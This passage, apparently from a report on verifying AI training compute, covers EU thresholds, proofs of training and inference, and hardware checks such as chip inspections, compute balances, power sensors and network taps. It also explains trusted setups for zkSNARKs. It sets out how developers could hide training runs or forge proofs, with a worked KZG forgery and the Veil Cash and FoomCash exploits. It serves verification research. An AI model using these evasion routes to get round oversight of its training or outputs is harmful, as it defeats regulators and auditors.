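| Total | about 2.2·10²⁵ | 6.3·10²⁴ | about 1.6·10²⁵ |

The proof covers 28% of the total. The table also leaves out the teacher's own training. If the teacher was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, that took another 9·10²⁵ operations, four times the table's total.

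### What the law counts

The Commission's 2025 guidelines count all compute that directly contributes to updating a model's weights. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The developer in the example is therefore over the threshold, at about 1.6·10²⁵ operations, even though its proof correctly shows 6.3·10²⁴.

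The discarded runs never updated the released model's weights, so on this wording they probably do not count. The same reasoning probably excludes the teacher's own training. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions. The declared and discarded runs together total 1.23·10²⁵ operations, so a developer that used no synthetic data would be above the threshold if discarded runs count and below it if they do not.

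A company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A third of the declared figure is 2.1·10²⁴ operations, while a third of the full EU count is about 5.4·10²⁴. A company that fine-tuned the model with 4·10²⁴ operations would be a provider by the first figure but not by the second, so an incomplete account can also lead companies that build on the model to misjudge their obligations.

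Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a US federal executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations until it was revoked in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed that year, sets the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning toward it. The developer's 2.2·10²⁵ operations are well below this threshold, and the total would exceed it only if a law also counted the teacher's own training.

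The EU may move its threshold too. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in April 2026 tens of models were about to pass it and the Commission had not committed to an update. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the July 2026 amendments to the Act did not roll back anything already in force. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends raising the threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced models.

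Erben and colleagues distinguish checking the compute a provider declares from checking that it has declared every run. For the first, they suggest comparing an estimate based on the model's size and data with one based on the chips and hours used. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the researchers treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. A proof of training would improve on this by giving an exact count. But in the example, both estimates would cover the same declared run and agree, so comparing them would not reveal the teacher.

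### Which hidden compute can a proof exclude?

Proofs are most useful against compute hidden in the starting weights. Computing those weights from a later beacon value, which is the safeguard against private data in them, also rules out undeclared earlier training. A developer starting from an existing model would have to prove that model's training too, along with the training of any model it was built on, back to a random start. The compute count would then include the operations in all these runs.

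A developer can still bring in outside compute through the training data. It can prove that a teacher model it has committed to generated a given passage, so an honest developer could account for its synthetic data. But no developer can prove that a passage was written without a model, because a person and a model can write the same words. A trusted archive could certify that its texts date from before capable language models existed, but the developer could still use a huge model to choose which of those texts to keep, and the proof would show only the chosen texts.

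A proof of training also doesn't reveal the search for good settings. The relation might include a learning rate of 0.0003, which controls how far each step moves the weights, but not the hundreds of experiments that led to it. When Tan and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different seeds, a proof for the chosen model would have accounted for about a thousandth of the compute. A public seed prevents a developer from choosing among finished models in this way, but the developer can still search for a learning rate beforehand using its own seeds.

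Proofs of inference can help rule out later fine-tuning. If the proof for a reply uses the same commitment as the proof of training, the weights that produced the reply came directly from the declared run. The developer may still have a fine-tuned copy for internal use.

### One run in two accounts

A developer could also use one real training run to account for the work of two clusters. Suppose each cluster can perform 6.3·10²⁴ operations in three months, and a separate inspector asks what each one did. The developer trained the declared model on the first cluster and a secret model on the second. It gives both inspectors a proof of the declared run, and both proofs are valid because a proof does not show where or when the computation took place.

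Comparing the two files might not reveal the trick, because the developer can commit to the same weights and data twice with different random numbers. The commitments are hiding and the proofs are zero-knowledge, so nobody else can tell that both files describe the same run.

One possible remedy is for the relation to output a public tag computed from the data and the finished weights without randomness, so that the same run always gives the same tag. Private cryptocurrencies use similar tags to stop people from spending a coin twice. But the developer could get a new tag with almost no extra compute by changing one example in the last batch and repeating only the last step.

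A safer design would give each run its own entry in a public register and derive its seed from that entry and a later beacon value. Two entries would then require different starting weights and a different order of examples from the first step, so one run could not satisfy both relations. Both inspectors would have to use the same register, which would still omit runs that nobody entered.

### zkLLMPoT proves a loss

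Researchers have proved training steps only for fairly small models or for limited kinds of fine-tuning. *zkLLMPoT* reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, one step for the 70-billion-weight model in the example would take about 71 days, and a full run has many thousands of steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a faster system, VeriLoRA, that takes about 250 seconds per step on a model with 13 billion weights, but it covers only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights.

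*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, appears to be far ahead of these, with reported times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. But despite its name it is a proof of evaluation, with the relation

v = L(f_θ(S))

Here θ is the committed weights, S is a text the auditor chooses after the commitment, L is an error measure chosen in advance, and v is the claimed result. The formula does not include any training step.

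Suppose one developer reaches a loss of 2.0 with 10²⁴ operations and another needs 10²⁶. Each can prove that its model has this loss, and so can a thief who copied the weights. The system can also prove that a model does better on the auditor's text than an earlier committed version, but not how the developer achieved the improvement or how much compute it took.

The team estimated these times by timing the main operations separately on artificial numbers, using the dimensions of real models and a text length of 512 tokens, and adding up the results. It did not time complete proofs for real models. A surprisingly low loss might still give regulators a reason to investigate. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute.

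### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to verify the training run itself, at the scale of the largest models. Before training, the developer commits to the model's design, the data and the starting weights. During training, its GPUs compute short fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, and a device on the network records fingerprints of the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks random steps and random values within them. The developer repeats those steps and proves in zero knowledge that the results match the fingerprints.

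The scheme saves computation by checking only a random sample of the numbers in a result. If 1% of the numbers are wrong, the probability that 4,605 random checks miss all of them is about 10⁻²⁰. The proofs also follow the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, so the developer does not have to convert the model to whole numbers.

The claimed overhead is 2% to 10% of the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run on the scale of the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Most of this comes from making the GPUs give exactly the same result each time. The team measured that slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2%, but only on eight GPUs and with a model of 7 billion weights. The other costs are estimates, including about $326,000 for a typical mix of proofs. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours.

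To enforce a compute limit, each step's proof would carry a running total, and the relation would require the total to stay below a limit declared in advance. A developer might try to cheat by training a larger model than it declared, but the committed weights would then have the wrong dimensions. If it ran extra steps, the network device would record more rounds of traffic than the declared steps require. If it trained on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the training batches would all miss the extra data with probability

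α^(−Q)

Seven checks would therefore catch a developer that used twice the declared data more than 99% of the time.

These checks cover only the declared run. In the worked example, the teacher could generate its 5 trillion tokens on another cluster, where no device records the traffic, and the running total would remain at 6.3·10²⁴. The total also starts at zero for any starting weights, because the base design does not establish their origin. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave that to a later upgrade.

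Even within the run, the network device has to be trustworthy. Otherwise, the developer could invent consistent fingerprints for a computation that never took place on those machines. Sampling is also likely to miss small changes. If the auditor checks 1,000 steps out of 100,000, there is only a 1% chance of checking a single altered step. One step adds little compute, so missing it hardly weakens a compute limit, but a few altered steps might be enough to plant a backdoor.

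Nobody has built the proposed system. Its designers estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward calculation, which determines how to change a language model's weights, in a GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. They want to demonstrate this first on a model with at least a million weights, and if they found a fundamental obstacle there, they would have to redesign the protocol. The base version excludes reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, and mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick.

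## What evidence could reveal training runs that were never logged?

Only evidence about hardware can rule out an unlogged run, because a proof of training looks the same whatever else the developer did. A large run is hard to hide because it occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks, and the chips need buildings, electricity and staff.

An inspector has to find out whether the known chips did undeclared work and whether the developer has other chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate goals, because a cheater will exploit whichever check is weaker.

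### Shavit's chip inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early and detailed design. Software built into each chip would freeze it at random moments, about once every ten days, and record a hash of the weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later examine randomly chosen chips and ask the developer for a transcript that leads to each recorded hash. A hash without a matching transcript would reveal an unlogged run.

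Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. Suppose a hidden run used 8% of a company's chips and left a hash on each of them. The chance that 28 randomly chosen chips all miss it is 0.92²⁸, or about 10%. Shavit also estimates that if there were 10 million advanced chips worldwide, about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

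The inspectors would have to trust the chip maker's software and their own ability to notice tampering. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, and mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. They estimate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost $120 billion. Shavit's design also misses chips sold without the necessary features, and it exempts some chips because their software can't reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling.

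### A compute balance

Inspectors can also compare the work that the declared chips could have done with the work that the developer has proved. Suppose a developer declares 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed for 90 days. They can perform

10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1·10²⁵ operations

If the proofs cover 2.5·10²⁵ operations, about 6·10²⁴ are unexplained. That is enough for another run as large as the one that trained the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example.

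The weak point is the 40%, called utilization. Small errors in it change the answer a great deal:

| Utilization | Possible operations | Unexplained operations |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3·10²⁵ | None: the proofs exceed the total by 1.7·10²⁴ |
| 35% | 2.7·10²⁵ | 2.2·10²⁴ |
| 40% | 3.1·10²⁵ | 6.1·10²⁴ |
| 45% | 3.5·10²⁵ | 1.0·10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.9·10²⁵ | 1.4·10²⁵ |

At 45% utilization, the gap is as large as the EU's threshold for a whole model. At 30%, the developer has proved more work than the chips could have done, so either the utilization estimate is too low or some of the work was done elsewhere. Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software, and that there is no simple way to infer it from outside measurements.

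One proposed solution is to assume that the declared work ran as efficiently as possible. If the best achievable utilization is 50%, the proved operations needed only 13.9 million of the 21.6 million available chip-hours, and the developer must explain the other 7.7 million. The developer then can't hide a second run by claiming that its software is slow, but an honest developer with slow software will have trouble explaining the gap.

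Chips will be idle some of the time. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies keep a ledger of every chip-hour, sorted by type of work, for an outside auditor to check. In their example, spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks account for 7% of the total. In the balance above, 7% is about 2.2·10²⁴ operations, over a third of the gap, so the auditor needs evidence that those chips were idle.

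### Repeated operations

Even an exact count of operations can be misleading, because chips do some work twice. To adjust the weights, training needs intermediate results from when the model processed the text. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so chips often discard them and recalculate them later. Processing the text takes two of the usual six operations per weight per token, so repeating all of it raises the total to eight. The 2.5·10²⁵ useful operations then take 3.3·10²⁵ actual ones. If the 40% utilization includes repeated work, that work alone could explain the whole gap.

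Baker and colleagues suggest estimating how many operations the chips performed from measurements such as power use, and capping how many the developer may claim for each useful one. The cap is difficult to set because some developers repeat calculations and others store the results. If the cap allows eight operations for every six useful ones, a developer that stores its results can hide 8.3·10²⁴ operations of other work. If it allows no repetition, an honest developer that repeats calculations would appear to be cheating. Another option is to check whether each period of chip time shows the power pattern expected from the declared job, but researchers' models of those patterns are not good enough.

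A developer can also inflate its declared work by claiming to have run the same job twice, or by submitting code full of useless calculations that it never performed. Inspectors can look for duplicate jobs, but Baker and colleagues expect the useless calculations to be harder to detect.

### Chips outside the balance

The balance covers only declared chips. If the developer has 2,000 undeclared chips in another building, those chips can perform 6.2·10²⁴ operations in the same 90 days without changing any number in the account.

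Inspectors can look for unlogged training runs by tracking the chips that could run them. A few companies make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors can try to follow each chip from the factory to its declared site and confirm later that it is still there. They can also look for undeclared sites using satellite images and records from companies that supply data centers. These methods depend on honest records from manufacturers, resellers and governments. They are likely to miss older chips that nobody tracked and small groups of chips in ordinary buildings. A company may also use rented chips without listing them in its own ledger.

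*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development needs a check on the chip inventory as well as on how companies use the chips. This includes proposals that only require safeguards, since a developer could switch the safeguards off on hidden chips.

### Power and network measurements

Power use can show what kind of work a known data center is doing. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this rhythm with example rates of 0.9 cycles a second for training and 0.5 for fine-tuning, and models ordinary inference without one. But a meter outside the building won't detect the rhythm if the power system suppresses a narrow band of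 frequencies around it.

Measuring closer to the chip gives more detail. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares the current flowing into a GPU with a reference recording of permitted work. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training and caught all 188 episodes in which a GPU divided its time between workloads. But it can fail without warning if the reference recording is corrupt, so inspectors have to trust whoever made the recording as well as whoever installed the sensor.

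Network taps record data instead of power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap on every link between a data center and the outside world. These taps would make it harder to take the finished weights from a hidden training run out of the building, though they would not directly prevent the run. A developer might still try to hide the weights in ordinary replies to customers, or use the model inside the data center. Taps between the machines would reveal more, because they could capture the numbers that chips exchange during training.

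With both taps and sensors, the inspector needs to know that the device records everything, and the developer needs to know that it doesn't leak secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides examine, with limits on how much data each device can send out.

### Recomputing random samples

A developer could record a training run in its ledger as customer service. To catch this, inspectors can pick random entries, rerun them and compare the results. This check will miss any job without an entry, unless a tap or sensor shows it took place. Inspectors also need somewhere to run the developer's secret model. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides guard, with the developer controlling what information leaves.

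Researchers disagree about how closely the results should match, because floating-point rounding can vary between runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to a different expert. At the AViD Workshop 2026, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype designed to overcome these problems.

One approach is to make the computation fully repeatable. DeepSeek describes the resulting slowdown in training as minimal, and Thinking Machines puts it at 5%, but it may be larger for a busy chatbot service. Other options are to record enough detail about each job to reproduce its rounding, or to accept small differences. Accepting differences disrupts the service least, but it gives a cheater some freedom to alter the results. Exact repetition seems worth a 5% slowdown when inspectors are checking a rival government, though perhaps not for routine audits of a company.

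### Insiders

People who work on a hidden run may report it. A whistleblower could reveal an undeclared building, a false ledger or a disabled sensor, so insiders are useful against almost every kind of cheating. A report is much more likely when more people know about the run. If each person had an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 92% with 50 people and 23% with five. In practice, the chances are not independent, because a developer can choose loyal staff. It may also need fewer staff as AI agents take over more of the work. Whistleblowing requires the inspector to trust the informant's account and the informant to trust that the inspector will prevent retaliation.

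Baker and colleagues combine these sources in a scheme with six layers:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
- power meters and other physical sensors
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Each layer includes ways of finding undeclared chips and is meant to work independently, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. In 2025, the team judged that the last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. It expected cheaters to be able to get around the first three until research and infrastructure had progressed substantially.

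At the AViD workshop, researchers described many of the methods as not yet ready for use at scale, and named proof of the compute used in training as a direction for future work. David (in Somerville) (2026) concludes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools are not ready. If governments agreed on a training pause now, they would probably have to switch off data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work.

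### Can proofs of inference show that chips are not training?

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Razzaq lists the specific use of letting a regulator confirm that hardware is serving a model. If serving customers takes up the full capacity of every chip, no capacity is left for training.

For this to work, the proofs have to account for nearly all the chip time. If the chips can perform C operations in a given period, and the inspector wants to rule out a hidden run of H operations, then the proofs must cover at least

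1 − H/C

of the chip time, assuming that hidden work would run at the same utilization. For the 10,000 chips above and a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, this is 68% over 90 days. Over a full year it is 92%, because a hidden run could proceed slowly in the gaps. For a million chips, it is 99.7% over just 90 days.

No current method of accounting is that precise. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could limit the error in a company's ledger to about 6%, even if the company were under strong pressure to cheat. With a million chips, 6% of 90 days' work is about 1.9·10²⁶ operations, almost 19 times the EU threshold. That error matters less for their purpose of measuring how much of a company's compute goes to improving its models.

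Proving every reply is currently impractical because FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time as serving does. But the provider could commit to a complete log of its requests and then prove a random sample. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 459 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. At FlashProve's batch speed, that many proofs would take one GPU about an hour and a quarter if every request fit within the 1,024-token limit. The inspector should give long requests a higher chance of being picked, because a few false ones could account for a lot of chip time.

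The sample shows that the logged replies are genuine, but not how long the chips spent on them. Chips serving language models often run at low utilization because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A provider could overstate this waiting time and use the difference for training. It could also compute the answer to a popular question once but log it a million times. The inspector still needs power measurements or a sensor on each chip.

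A proof doesn't show where a computation took place, so a provider could answer its customers from an undeclared data center and run unlogged training on the declared chips. A network tap at the declared site would show whether the replies left from there.

The declared chips may be contributing to training even if they only run inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, and the developer uses the best ones to adjust its weights. Generating the attempts is inference, and so is generating synthetic data, which in the earlier example took more operations than the declared run. A provider could produce valid proofs for all of this inference and then adjust the weights on a much smaller set of hidden chips. Dean and Larsen's ledger therefore records whether each inference job feeds into training, but a proof of inference can't confirm that entry because it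 doesn't show how the output is used.

In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) supports work on such checks but warns against relying on them alone. They suit a complete pause on training, because any training would be a violation. An agreement that allowed some training would also need a way to check that permitted runs stayed within limits.

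## What does a trusted setup require people to trust?

A trusted setup requires people to trust that nobody kept the secret number used to create a proof system's public parameters. Anyone who knows that number can forge proofs that a verifier cannot tell from honest ones. For example, a developer with the number could forge a proof of a false test score for its model.

*How do trusted setups work?* (Buterin, 2022) explains that the people who generate the secret have no further role once they have published the parameters and deleted the secret.

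Some proof systems need only a few random values with no known relationship between them, and anyone can produce those by hashing a public phrase. Others need the successive powers of a single number τ (τ, τ², τ³ and so on) in hidden form. Hashing can't produce these because its outputs are unrelated, so someone has to start from τ itself.

### Forging a proof with the secret

The best-known use of such powers is the KZG polynomial commitment, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. A polynomial's coefficients can store data, such as a model's weights. The prover commits to a polynomial p by publishing its value at the secret point τ, and can later prove p's value at any other point.

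Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 97, the secret is τ = 5, and p(X) = X² + 1. The commitment is p(5) = 26. A verifier asks for p(2), and the prover correctly answers 5. Since p(X) − 5 is zero when X = 2, it divides exactly by X − 2:

(X² + 1 − 5) / (X − 2) = X + 2

The prover sends 7, the value of this quotient at τ. The verifier checks that this value times (τ − 2) equals the commitment minus the answer. Since 7 × 3 = 21 and 26 − 5 = 21, the answer passes.

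Now suppose the prover claims that p(2) = 10. Dividing X² + 1 − 10 by X − 2 leaves a remainder, so an honest prover has no quotient to send. But someone who knows τ only needs a number that, multiplied by 3, gives 26 − 10 = 16 modulo 97. The verifier will accept 70, because 70 × 3 = 210, which is 16 modulo 97.

The commitment 26 now opens to two different answers, so it is no longer binding. *SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, notes that this breaks the soundness of every proof system built on KZG commitments.

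Real systems hide these values in elliptic-curve points. Anyone can add two points or multiply a point by a known number, but nobody has a feasible way to work out the number hidden in a point. If [n] denotes the point that hides n, the setup publishes [1], [5] and [25]. The prover computes its commitment as [25] + [1] = [26] and its quotient as [5] + 2·[1] = [7], without learning τ. It can also compute [16], but getting from [16] to [70] would require dividing by τ − 2, which the prover does not know.

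The verifier doesn't learn τ either. It uses a pairing, an operation on two points, to check a multiplication of hidden numbers. Real systems use a prime of about 77 digits instead of 97, so nobody can find τ by trying every value.

### A ceremony, step by step

One person could generate τ and promise to delete it, but could not prove that she kept no copy. So in a setup ceremony, many people build τ together, each multiplying in their own secret number. The example below has two participants, Alice and Bob, and produces the parameters used above.

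| Step | Multiplier | Published points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | [1], [1] |
| Alice | 3 (secret) | [3], [9] |
| Bob | 10 (secret) | [30], [27] |
| Beacon | 81 (public) | [5], [25] |

The second point must hide the square of the number in the first, so Alice multiplies it by 3² and Bob by 10², for a combined factor of 900, or 27 modulo 97. The final secret is τ = 3 × 10 × 81 = 2,430, or 5 modulo 97.

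*Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation* (Bottinelli, 2020) explains how Bob could cheat if nobody checked his work. He could discard Alice's points and publish new ones computed from a number he chose, so that he alone would know τ. To prevent this, each participant publishes an update proof along with the new points. The proof shows that the participant knows the multiplier, that the points still hide successive powers, and that the multiplier isn't zero, since a zero multiplier would erase everyone's contribution.

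To prove that he knows his multiplier, Bob uses a hash to get a random point R. He then publishes [10] and 10·R, and a pairing confirms that the same multiplier produced both. Another pairing confirms that this multiplier turned Alice's [3] into [30]. Bob can't make the result a τ that he knows, because he would need to know Alice's 3 to choose the right multiplier.

The last participant can still influence the result slightly, for example by trying different multipliers until the published parameters begin with a zero. Many ceremonies therefore end with a multiplier from a public beacon, whose value nobody can know in advance. The organizers of one ceremony for the cryptocurrency Zcash obtained this multiplier by repeatedly hashing the identifier of a Bitcoin block they had chosen before it was mined. *Snarky Ceremonies*, by Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues, proves that the beacon is unnecessary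 for Groth16, a widely used zkSNARK, because this slight influence does not help anyone forge proofs.

If Bob destroys his 10, Alice knows only that τ is 3 × 81 times his number. Bob's number could be anything from 1 to 96, so τ could be too. The same would be true if Bob were the only honest person among a thousand, which is why a ceremony is said to be secure if at least one participant is honest.

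Even a secure beacon cannot keep τ secret if every participant is malicious. The beacon's 81 is public, so if Alice and Bob share their numbers, they can multiply 3 by 10 by 81 and recover τ. Wang and colleagues write that the protocol remains secure in this case, but their claim cannot apply to the secrecy of τ.

### What an honest participant has to do

An honest participant must choose a number that nobody can guess and then destroy it, but can accidentally fail at either step. Bottinelli warns that a program can leave secrets in the computer's memory after it has finished with them. The compiler, which translates the program into machine code, sometimes removes commands to erase these secrets because the commands seem to have no effect.

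A faulty random number generator is worse, because every participant who uses the same program could contribute a guessable number, even if all of them are honest. Bottinelli recommends that participants use independently written programs and different kinds of computers.

The original Zcash ceremony in 2016 had six participants. In 2023, a ceremony for the Ethereum blockchain received 141,416 contributions over 208 days. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) reports that many came from linked addresses under one person's control, so the number of independent participants was lower. The repeated contributions did not weaken the setup, which is secure as long as at least one contribution is honest.

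The organizers also accepted 14 special contributions, some of which took their randomness from sources such as a dice tower or a chemical explosion. The special contributions protect against a fault in the ordinary software. Some contributors documented their work publicly, which makes it less likely that one organizer invented all the contributors.

People who did not take part in the ceremony need records to check it. Wang and colleagues found more than 40 ceremonies, and none had all the properties they consider desirable. All depended on a central coordinator, and many projects had not kept the intermediate results. A few had not kept the final results either, so nobody can now check those ceremonies from start to finish.

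### One setup for all models or one for each

A circuit is the set of equations for a computation, and a universal setup works for any circuit up to a maximum size. KZG commitments need only a universal setup. So do PLONK, a popular proof system built on them, and some versions of the proof library Halo2.

Developers can often reuse an existing universal setup. *Perpetual Powers of Tau* describes a ceremony that has been open to new contributions since 2019 and supports circuits with up to 2²⁸ constraints, or about 268 million equations. Llama 4 Maverick, a large language model, uses 17 billion weights per token, so a circuit with one equation per weight would be more than 60 times too big. Developers would have to split the computation or use shortcuts for matrix multiplication.

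Groth16 requires a second phase for each circuit. Suppose the circuit corresponds to the polynomial 3X + 1. After the first phase, anyone can compute its value at τ in hidden form, as 3·[5] + [1] = [16]. In the second phase, Alice and Bob multiply this point by new secrets, say 2 and 4, and get [31], since 16 × 8 = 128, which is 31 modulo 97. Another circuit might correspond to 3X + 2, which gives [17]. Alice and Bob have destroyed their secrets, so they can't multiply this point by the same 8 and need another ceremony. Kohlweiss and colleagues prove that Groth16 is secure if each phase has at least one honest participant.

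In return, Groth16 proofs are tiny, at 128 bytes, and quick to check.

A neural network's circuit depends on details such as the number and size of the layers, the rounding rules and the maximum length of the text. Changing the architecture therefore requires a new second phase of the setup. Retraining the model requires one only if the developer writes the weights into the circuit as constants. If the weights are part of the witness instead, retraining doesn't change the circuit, so the old setup still works.

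Larger circuits also make it harder to find participants. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, each contribution to Ethereum's ceremony involved 7.21 megabytes of data and took about three minutes. For DeGate, a cryptocurrency exchange that used Groth16, each contribution involved 370 gigabytes and took 14 hours, and only five people contributed. A Groth16 ceremony for a large AI model could well struggle to find participants too, unless the developer split the model's computation into small repeated pieces that could share a circuit.

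### Veil Cash and FoomCash

In February 2026, two cryptocurrency projects lost money because they had skipped the second phase of a Groth16 setup. A Groth16 proof consists of three points, A, B and C. The verifier combines them with fixed parameters α, β, γ and δ, and with a value v that it computes from the public statement. In terms of the hidden numbers, it checks that

A·B = α·β + v·γ + C·δ

After a proper setup, γ and δ have no known relationship, so a cheat can't choose C to cancel the term that contains the statement. But snarkjs, the tool both projects used, starts with the same placeholder for γ and δ. Someone has to run a command that contributes randomness to the second phase and changes δ. Neither project had done so. With γ = δ, an attacker can choose A = α, B = β and C = −v, and the right side becomes

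α·β + v·γ − v·γ = α·β

which equals A·B for any statement, true or false. The attacker needs no secret, because the points that hide α, β and v are public. In zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, the security firm uses this method to forge a proof that someone knows two factors of 999, without supplying any factors.

Veil Cash let users deposit 0.1 ether, the currency of Ethereum, and later withdraw it by proving that they had made a deposit. According to DefiLlama, an attacker withdrew 29 times on February 20–21 without depositing anything and took 2.9 ether, then worth about $5,700. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that the attacker later returned all of it.

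FoomCash, a lottery, lost much more on February 26. Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* puts the total at $2.26 million. The security firm Decurity took most of the money before criminals could and returned $1.84 million, for a fee of $100,000. Another researcher kept $320,000 as the prize in a public hacking challenge that FoomCash had set. FoomCash's net loss was therefore about $420,000.

zkSecurity describes these as the first known exploits of zero-knowledge circuits in live use. Auditors had examined Veil Cash's code, but the verifier was outside the scope of their work. Anyone could have found the fault by checking whether two public parameters were equal. zkSecurity says that it will now insist on reviewing deployment scripts as well.

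### The Zcash flaw

In February 2019, Zcash's developer disclosed a subtler problem. The 2014 paper behind Zcash's first proof system contained a mistake in its procedure for generating the parameters, so the 2016 ceremony computed extra values that no honest prover needed. The software left these values out of the parameters it distributed, but they remained in the ceremony's public transcript. Anyone who downloaded the transcript could turn a valid proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another, and so create counterfeit money undetected. The equivalent for a model would be turning a proof of one reply into a proof of a different reply.

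According to Electric Coin Company's *Zcash Counterfeiting Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2019), a company cryptographer found the flaw in March 2018. The company took the transcript offline, falsely said it had been deleted by accident, and secretly included a fix in an upgrade that October. The company found no evidence of counterfeiting. Expert reviewers had missed the flaw for years, and the original system had no security proof of its own.

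This attack would have worked even if all six participants had destroyed their secrets. People who rely on a setup therefore have to trust the procedure as well as the participants. The Veil Cash and FoomCash cases show that they also need to check that the procedure was followed.

### Setups for proofs about models

Some of the main tools for proving AI computations need a trusted setup. EZKL, which converts a neural network into a zkSNARK circuit, is built on Halo2 (Cho 2025, *ZKML*). The original Halo2 needs no trusted setup, but EZKL uses a version with KZG commitments, which requires a universal trusted setup.

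Cho also lists circomlib-ml, a collection of neural network components written in Circom, the circuit language that Veil Cash and FoomCash used. Developers commonly combine Circom with snarkjs and Groth16. Each network built this way needs its own second phase, and its developer could make the same mistake as the two cryptocurrency projects. snarkjs also supports PLONK, which doesn't need a second phase.

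Suppose a developer wants to prove a test score to an auditor, and neither trusts the other. The developer has the most to gain from a forged proof, so the auditor should not accept a setup whose only participants are the developer and its partners. The simplest solution is for the auditor to take part in the setup. If the auditor chooses its secret number at random and then destroys it, the developer cannot know τ, even if everyone else in the ceremony works for the developer. With Groth16, the auditor has to contribute to both phases.

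An auditor can take the result of an old public ceremony, add a contribution, and require the developer to use the new parameters. The auditor doesn't have to investigate the earlier participants, because Kohlweiss and colleagues show that someone who contributed honestly only has to check the chain of contributions from their own onward.

Auditors have to contribute to the setup before the developer commits to its model. In the KZG example, a further contribution of 2 would change τ from 5 to 10, and the commitment to the same polynomial would change from 26 to 10² + 1 = 101, or 4 modulo 97. If several auditors joined at different times, the developer would need a separate commitment for each, and evidence that all the commitments were to the same weights. It is better for all the auditors to contribute to one setup at the start.

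The developer also has a reason to take part, because an auditor who knew τ could forge a proof that the committed model had given a dangerous reply. If the developer contributes its own number and destroys it, it is protected against such a forgery even if everyone else colludes.

The developer doesn't have to take part in the setup to keep its model's weights secret. Kohlweiss and colleagues prove that Groth16 proofs remain zero-knowledge even if every participant in the setup was dishonest, provided that the parameters pass the public checks. *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK* (Bowe, Gabizon and Green, 2017) gives a similar guarantee for the protocol behind Zcash's first ceremony. The developer should therefore run those checks before it makes any proofs.

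Soundness has no such protection, because zero knowledge requires an algorithm that can imitate proofs without the witness. In these systems, that algorithm uses the secret from the setup, so anyone who knows the secret can also forge proofs of false statements. Kohlweiss and colleagues cite a general theorem that a non-interactive zero-knowledge system cannot remain sound when a cheat has chosen all of its parameters.

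An auditor that contributes its own number has strong evidence that the setup is secure. Customers who rely on the same proofs have weaker evidence, because they have to trust that the auditor destroyed its number and did not share it with the developer. A public ceremony with customers' groups, rival companies and regulators from several countries would give more people a participant they trust. Before accepting proofs, the auditor should also confirm that the verifier uses the parameters from the ceremony.

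### Proof systems without a trusted setup

Transparent proof systems use only public parameters. The best-known family, STARKs, relies mainly on hashes. The prover computes a polynomial's values at many points and commits to the list with a hash. It then reveals the values at randomly chosen points, and a test called FRI checks that the list nearly matches a polynomial of limited degree. STARKs need no trusted setup (OtterSec, 2026), so nobody has to keep a secret or run a setup ceremony. They can still fail in other ways, such as through errors in how the software generates the random challenges.

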